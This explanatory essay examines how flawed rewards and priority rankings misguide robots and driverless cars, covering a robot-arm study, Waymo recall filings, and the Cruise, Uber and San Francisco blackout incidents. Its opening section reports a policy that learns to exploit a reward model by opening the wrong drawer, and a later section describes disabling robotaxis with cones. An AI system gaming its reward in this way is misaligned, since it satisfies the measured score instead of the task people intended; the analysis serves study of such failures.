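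### An arm that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest separation of reward from physics. The researchers trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of several. Some policies learned from Robometer, a reward model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. Others learned from the simulator's own record of how far the task was complete. The simulator, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same. The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of results.

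| Training reward | Requested drawer opened (%) | Wrong drawer opened instead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with edited images | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer raised the success rate but also nearly tripled the rate of opening the wrong drawer, so a developer who tracked only success would have seen an improvement. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than with the simulator's record, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points, and the same pattern appeared in simulation. Since only the reward differed, errors in the physics cannot explain the gap. The fault is in the reward, but it arises from how the reward model processes images, so it is also a fault of perception.

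Success and wrong-drawer rates both rise because most failures score much lower than opening any drawer. Suppose that 17 percent of attempts succeed and score 0.65, 14 percent open the wrong drawer and score 0.60, and the other 69 percent score 0.10. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where R is its score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, successes rise to 32 percent and wrong drawers to 24 percent, although the reward model ranks success first. The problem didn't show in Robometer's overall accuracy because Robometer distinguished successes well from failures as a whole, but hardly better than chance from wrong drawers.

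Luo and colleagues' repair keeps the reward model and changes the images it scores. They re-rendered each attempt with all objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. GIFT similarly translates a scene before scoring it with an unchanged reward. Re-rendering is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every object, but training on real footage would need another way to edit the scene.

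Developers can look for this fault before training by checking whether a wrong outcome scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. After training on Robometer, the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the arrangement they had predicted and did not rise in the other two.

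## Recall filings on driverless cars, 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues could attribute the wrong drawer to the reward because they changed nothing else. Outsiders see only what a car did on a public road, but a recall filing adds the company's explanation. When a carmaker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it reports the defect, its history and the repair to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, filed three such reports between December 2025 and June 2026 and announced two more recalls in November 2026. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it carries out recalls itself by updating the software or limiting where the cars may drive.

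The three filings describe which of two aims Waymo's software puts first when it can't satisfy both. They contain no reward function, and Waymo does not reveal whether the software computes these priorities from numerical scores, follows handwritten rules or learned them from data. The word "reward" therefore applies here only by analogy. Like a reward, a ranking of aims defines which outcome is better, and a ranking that is right in every situation its designers tested can still be wrong in a new one.

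### A courtesy rule and stopped school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait while children cross. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

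An example with invented numbers shows how an old rule can become dangerous in this way. Suppose the software deducts 10 points for passing a stopped school bus and 15 for blocking a priority vehicle, and let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in the way. The expected penalty is 15*q* points for waiting and 10 for moving, so the car moves once *q* exceeds two-thirds. If the old prediction method never put *q* above 0.2, the car always waited, and no test with that method could have revealed that blocking carried the larger penalty. If the new method puts *q* at 0.8, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 12 points and the car moves.

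The release changed an estimate that fed into the decision but left the streets and the courtesy rule the same, which resembles a shift in observations more than a shift in the world. A faulty prediction triggered the behavior, but it could do harm only because the software ranked courtesy above waiting for children. A team that checked the software's priorities only when entering a new city would have missed the problem, because the change came from a software update.

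Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events identified the cause. NHTSA opened its own inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17 in response to media reports, and told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that the agency would look for similar incidents. On October 30, Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The company linked 12 citations to the behavior, all dated between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions.

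The fix changed the ranking so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the model above, Waymo could get the same result by raising the deduction for passing a bus from 10 points to anything above 15. Waiting never loses the car more than 15 points, so it would wait whatever the value of *q*. This repair is more robust than a better predictor because it would still work if the predictions changed again. But it works only if the car recognizes the bus, just as the delivery robot's water penalty works only if its water detector works.

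School officials in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were boarding and leaving buses, which would have narrowed the cars' operating domain. Waymo declined, and according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it believed its recent software fixes were enough.

### The regulator's query a year later

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that opening a query is not a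 finding that the fix failed.

Without the total number of incidents and their dates, knowing that most came after the fix is weak evidence of how well it worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car got the fix, and roughly 36 school weeks, allowing for holidays, then passed before the query. If the fix had done nothing and incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, 36 out of every 45, or 80 percent, would have come afterwards. If the fix had cut the weekly rate by 70 percent, most incidents would still have come afterwards, because the later period would have produced as many as 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 weeks at the old rate, compared with 9 weeks before the fix. The finding therefore rules out a fix that ended the incidents, but it is consistent with one that did nothing and with one that prevented most of them.

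Sources differ on how many violations followed the update. Claims Journal gives 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by public schools in Atlanta, without specifying how many came after the update. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, dates all 19 Austin violations after it, while the trade site selfdrivingcars360 reports at least 24 further violations in Austin. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was still crossing. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

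The later incidents may also have had other causes, which NHTSA's query is meant to determine. Wilson describes one violation after a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, misidentified a school bus. No ranking inside the car could have prevented that error, because the wrong information came from a person. If most of the later cases are like this, the ranking may be sound and the cars may need better recognition. If the cars identified the bus correctly and still drove on, the new ranking either failed or left out an aim that can override it. Telling these explanations apart requires Waymo's logs.

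Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without an officer or a camera recording it, and the September 22 event brought no citation.

### Water on a 40 mph road

Waymo's flood recall covers 3,791 vehicles and stems from the April 2026 case in which an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and kept going. According to selfdrivingcars360, this happened in San Antonio, and the water swept the car into a creek. In the filing that NHTSA received on May 6, Waymo describes the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, where a car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

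Waymo gives no cause. The software may have been trading off two dangers, since a car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind. Slowing is a compromise that makes sense for a puddle but not for deep water, because the car still ends up in the water. Alternatively, the software may have underestimated the depth, a possibility that the word "potentially" in Waymo's account leaves open. The first would be a fault in how the software ranks dangers and the second a fault in perception, and the published facts fit both.

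Without waiting to find out, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes on the day of the incident to bar its cars from additional places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In the terms used for the delivery robot, it narrowed the operating domain and left the reward unchanged. This took less than a day, whereas the school-bus fix reached the last car about eight weeks after the first known event.

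The main advantage of this kind of repair is speed, but it does not help a car that meets water anyway. If a storm drain backs up on a dry afternoon, neither the forecast nor the map will keep the car away, and the software will respond to the water as it did in April. Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy and wrote that it was developing a final one. In its reply, NHTSA listed the final remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

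### Closed freeway lanes

The third filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel and 13 events in which cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

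Waymo attributes the Phoenix cases to a failure to recognize the closure, and the Bay Area cases to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, a failure to recognize the construction zone, or both. Wrong priorities would be a ranking fault. For example, a car might avoid a merging truck by steering into a lane where people may be working. Failing to recognize the zone would be a perception fault. Because Waymo joins the two Bay Area explanations with "and/or", an outsider cannot tell how many of the seven cars had each fault, or whether some had both.

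Elliot Slade, who rode in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" near a point where several lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account fits either explanation, since a crowded merge could make other hazards seem more urgent than the cones or make the cones harder to interpret.

In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised only general improvements around construction zones. In the amended version of July 2, it specified that the new software recognizes construction zones better, ranks them higher relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. It began installing the software on June 16, began resuming freeway trips on June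 25, and had updated every car by June 29.

Slowing down in a suspected construction zone is the most interesting of these changes because it does not require certainty. Suppose a car estimates a 30 percent chance that it is in a construction zone. A rule that applies only above 50 percent would let it continue at full speed, even if construction zones were given a higher priority. A rule that lowers the speed at 30 percent limits the harm if the zone is real and delays the car by a few seconds if it is not. A robust planner makes the same trade-off. As with the flood, though, a car that slows down in a real construction zone is still somewhere it should not be.

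### The incidents of October and November

Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, when cars drove into an active construction zone. None caused a collision or an injury. On November 10, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock on a California freeway, briefly using the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

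Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a rolling roadblock, in which a police car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes. Officers use it to hold traffic back while a crew removes debris or deals with a crash. It has no cones or signs and appears on no map of planned closures. A person who has never seen one can usually guess what the officer wants, but software that has never encountered one might treat the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake. Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

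*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported on November 17 that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also links the ban to construction zones. A DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into areas with construction workers, vehicles and equipment.

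Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A recall followed on November 20, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. When Rivers wrote on November 30, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

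### Police hand signals

Waymo announced a second recall of 4,488 vehicles on the same day. Hogan treats the two as a single recall, but Rivers lists them separately, and they concern different behavior. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the NHTSA notice, a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal could then enter the intersection without permission. The recall applies to software older than the September 17, 2026 update, so the repair came about two months before the recall.

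As with the school buses, the car detects that it has to stop, stops, and then moves before it is allowed to. No published account shows that the causes are related, but both cases suggest that engineers should test whether a car stops, how long it waits, and what can make it move too early.

An adversary can also exploit hand signals. Hogan asks what should happen if the person who waves a car through a red light is not a police officer. If hand signals outrank traffic lights, anyone who can pass for an officer can send the car into cross traffic. If they do not, the car will ignore real officers when the lights are out or a crowd is leaving a stadium. No fixed ranking can solve this, because the right order depends on who is signaling. The car has to identify the person correctly or ask someone who can.

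### Which repairs lasted

Some of Waymo's repairs changed the ranking of the cars' objectives, others improved recognition, and the rest withdrew the cars from the conditions that caused problems.

| Problem | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | New ranking and other changes, November 2025 | More violations; NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads | Withdrawal from risky places and weather, April 2026 | Final remedy still pending in May 2026 |
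| Freeway work zones | Temporary withdrawal, then better awareness of closures, April 2026 | Seven cars entered closed lanes on May 18 |
| Freeway work zones | Temporary withdrawal, then better recognition, a new ranking and lower speed, June 2026 | Eleven incidents from October 1 to November 9 |
| Freeway work zones | Withdrawal from all freeways, November 2026 | Still in force on November 30 |
| Police hand signals | Software update, September 2026 | Recall in November 2026 |

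Two of the software repairs have a public record of several months, and violations continued after both. This does not show that changing the ranking was a mistake, because Waymo changed several things at once each time, and a car can still go wrong for other reasons when the new ranking works as intended. If half of the original freeway failures came from ranking and half from recognition, a perfect new ranking would remove only the first half, and a casual observer would still see cars entering the same kind of lane.

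Keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but only while the restriction lasts. Waymo had lifted freeway restrictions twice in 2026, and cars entered construction zones again each time. The restrictions gave the company time for a repair but didn't test whether the repair worked. They also have the largest drawbacks, because passengers lose the fastest routes in five cities and cars on local streets encounter more pedestrians and crossings.

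Waymo's choice of repair also depended on how easily it could describe the conditions to avoid. It could identify freeways from a map and flood risks from a forecast, but a school bus can stop on almost any residential street. Avoiding every stopped bus would have meant giving up much of the service at certain hours. The Austin district wanted a ban around schools, but that alone would have covered only part of each bus route.

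### How far the filings can be trusted

All of this evidence comes from Waymo, as do the causal explanations. Waymo has the logs, chooses which events belong to a defect, and decides how to describe them. NHTSA publishes the report but does not vouch for its reasoning. The school-bus account is the most credible of the three because it identifies a specific release, gives a mechanism, and fits the dates of the citations. However, NHTSA's query gives reason to doubt it, at least as a full explanation. The best outside evidence comes from the school districts, which recorded violations without Waymo's help.

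The filings also give counts without the totals needed to calculate rates. Waymo estimates that 100 percent of the recalled cars have the defect because they all run the same software, not because they all misbehaved. Calculating a rate from the 12 citations requires knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus. The rate is one citation per 256 encounters if each of the 3,067 cars met one such bus during the seven weeks of citations, and about one per 9,500 if each car met one every school day. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the company left those figures out of the filing.

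Event counts can also make a defect look more frequent than it is. The 13 work-zone events of the spring took place on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. Human drivers who face a confusing closure make different mistakes, and many make none, but cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake. The 13 events may therefore reflect as few as three situations that the software could not handle. The shared software also makes the defect more dangerous, because every car that follows can repeat the first car's mistake.

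The absence of collisions in the school-bus and closed-lane cases also needs careful interpretation. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which distinguishes them from a distracted driver. But there were few enough bus-passing events that luck could partly explain the absence of collisions. In a separate case, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. The agency's opening summary does not connect that crash with school buses or with the ranking of aims.

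Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes, and its system had driven more than 100 million miles by the time of the school-bus investigation. The crash figure can be accurate despite the recalls, because most miles involve no bus, flood or closed lane, and a system can drive those miles very well while handling a rare situation badly every time.

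A defect that makes cars drive into closed lanes would hardly change the crash rate, even if it killed someone. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have one, which is 95 percent fewer. A fatal crash in a construction zone would raise Waymo's count to two, which is still 90 percent fewer. Independent researchers can test the company's figure against the crash reports that NHTSA requires. For a passenger who wants to know whether the average ride is safe, such a study is better evidence than any recall. It would not help a highway crew much, because the crew needs to know how often a car that reaches a closed lane drives into it. Calculating that requires the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, which neither the crash rate nor the recall filings include.

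## Incidents in which driverless cars followed fallback rules

Designers also have to decide what a car does when its software cannot work out what is happening. They usually write a fixed, cautious fallback rule that makes the car stop, pull over or ask a person. Engineers call the stable stop that the car should reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal. A fallback rule may therefore not avoid the problem of writing a reward for unknown conditions, even though stopping looks safe anywhere.

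### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

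Waymo (2026) told state regulators that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

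*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold, so the backup for the stuck cars was overloaded too. Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, likely in part because cars waiting for an answer could not drive themselves home.

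Waymo blames the backlog, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that some experts suspected the blackout had cut the cars off from their remote workers. In that case, extra staff would not have helped. Almost all the stopped cars eventually drove on, which fits either a backlog or a temporary loss of signal.

Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. The rule therefore depended on the fleet being small, although it did not mention fleet size.

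### Why a rule that suits one car can fail a fleet

Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, so the numbers in the following queue calculation are illustrative.

Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. On an ordinary day, 800 cars each send one request an hour and rarely wait. During a blackout, each moving car sends two requests an hour. One car still takes only a minute of a worker's time per hour, but the fleet now sends up to 1,600 requests an hour, more than the workers can answer.

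The backlog stops growing at some point, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Let *N* be the number of cars, λ the hourly requests from each moving car, and *C* the number of requests the team can answer per hour. The number of waiting cars, *W*, settles where new requests match answers:

$$\lambda\,(N-W) = C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = N - \frac{C}{\lambda}$$

Here *W* = 800 − 600 = 200, and each car waits 200/1,200 of an hour, or 10 minutes. A fleet of fewer than 600 cars would have no lasting backlog. Each car added beyond 600 leaves one more car stationary.

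Hiring in proportion to the fleet does not solve this. With ten times as many cars and workers, a quarter of the cars would still be waiting for help, and that would be 2,000 cars in the same city. A team just large enough for ordinary days, when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, will be too small when a blackout makes them all need help at once, whatever the size of the fleet.

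Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that managing requests poorly can cause spiraling delays. If every 100 stationary cars cause each moving car to send one extra request per hour, the number of waiting cars settles at about 660 instead of 200, and the wait at 33 minutes. Halving the original rate of two requests an hour at the start would prevent the backlog, but halving it after the jam had formed would still leave about 640 cars waiting, because the jam would by then be causing most of the requests.

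This supports Koopman's view, quoted by Fortune, that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. But the two are hard to separate, because the software's rule of waiting for an answer made the cars depend on the size of the team.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, which helps staff act before a jam forms. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lowers the request rate, λ.

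### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

In an earlier San Francisco incident, waiting for a person would have been the better rule. On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an outside investigation that includes a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent.

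| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer because something is in its lane |
| 0 | It hits the woman at about 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a separate rule for immediate stops |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

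The correct response to this frontal impact was an emergency stop. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors that tracked nearby objects detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and treated the collision as a side impact. It therefore chose a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not recognize this because a lane edge was mislabeled in its map.

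Errors in perception and mapping triggered the pullover, but the rule was also at fault. When choosing a response to a collision, the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The rule therefore let the car move after hitting a possible person without first locating that person. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

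Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their help, and suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that clears the road quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* gives some support to this suggestion, because in it Cruise describes the maneuver as a way to minimize both safety risks and "other disruption".

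A rough calculation shows why waiting for a remote worker can be right after a collision but wrong at a dark traffic signal. Suppose designers would accept 1,000 hours of blocked traffic to prevent one serious injury, and that the worker would always spot the danger. A five-second wait is then worthwhile if the risk of such an injury is above 5/3,600,000, or 1 in 720,000. For a ten-minute wait, the threshold is 1 in 6,000. After a collision with a possible pedestrian, the risk is far above both thresholds, so the car should wait either way. At a dark signal, the risk of crossing unaided might lie between them, in which case the car should request help if answers come quickly and otherwise cross carefully.

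Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the defect description that NHTSA quotes, the car could pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was not the desired response. Cruise installed a software update to correct this on its supervised test fleet, according to a company statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International.

### A one-second delay before braking

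An earlier fallback rule relied on a person inside the car. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains why the software did not brake in time.

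The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her movement at each switch. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along a lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough at first, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after tracking them steadily as a pedestrian.

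The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her. Uber had introduced this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. It would not brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was traveling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

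The safety of the delay depended on the operator's attention, but she had been looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, but also that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had begun testing with one operator per car instead of two, removing a second person who might have noticed the danger.

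To prevent the crash, the software had to recognize the danger sooner, because braking without the delay would only have reduced the impact speed. Braking at the software's limit of 7 meters per second squared from the moment it recognized the emergency would have reduced that speed to about 18 mph if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, and within that limit the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 mph.

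Uber's later changes addressed both problems. The new software kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In a simulation of the crash, it started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber also shortened the delay in steps and then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. Either the delay had never been necessary or the other improvements had made it unnecessary, and Uber could find out only by testing the rule again.

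### Traffic cones and deliberate obstruction

A fixed rule is also predictable, so anyone who wants to stop a car can exploit it. In 2023, people in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them. With no driver to remove the cone, a car had to wait for help. The method was easy and reliable, and it did not damage the car. Unlike the researchers who attacked KataGo, the people placing cones did not need to train an opponent or understand the software.

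Disabling a car with a cone also takes less effort than recovering it. If one person can place a cone every two minutes and the company needs 20 minutes to get each car moving again, ten cars are out of service at any time. When those cars call for remote help, they may also delay help for cars facing a real hazard. Stopped cars are also easy targets for other interference. The NTSB lists two incidents before the Tempe crash in which a passing pedestrian vandalized a stationary Uber test car.

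Making cars ignore such interference would be dangerous, because an object on the car can block its sensors and a cone on the road may protect a worker. A company can make obstruction less rewarding by sending staff quickly or by keeping some remote workers free for emergencies. Like the delivery robot's flood warnings, Waymo's blackout marking needs protection from tampering, because a false marking might cause cars to cross dark signals with fewer checks.

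### The case for fallback rules

In the Cruise crash, the rule that responded to uneven wheel rotation stopped the car after it had dragged a person 20 feet. Without the rule, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. The rule worked even though the software had not recognized that anyone was under the car. The main advantage of a simple fallback is that it needs only one reliable sign of trouble, not a correct account of the whole situation.

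Uber had disabled a fallback of this kind, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, during testing to avoid possible radar interference. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so Volvo's system could stay on.

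The benefit of confirmation requests during the blackout is harder to estimate. Without them, Waymo's cars would probably have blocked fewer streets, but some might have entered an intersection at the wrong moment. Waymo has published the number of crossings but not how often a remote worker told a car not to cross, which would be the most useful figure. If that almost never happened, the requests added delay and little safety.

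Waymo told the supervisors that it had improved training for its hotline staff and introduced a system for handling urgent problems first, but it did not say when it would have more capacity. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse those plans with public agencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, favor additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. A company would then have to show again that its fallback rules work before adding more cars, much as it would before driving in new weather or on new roads.
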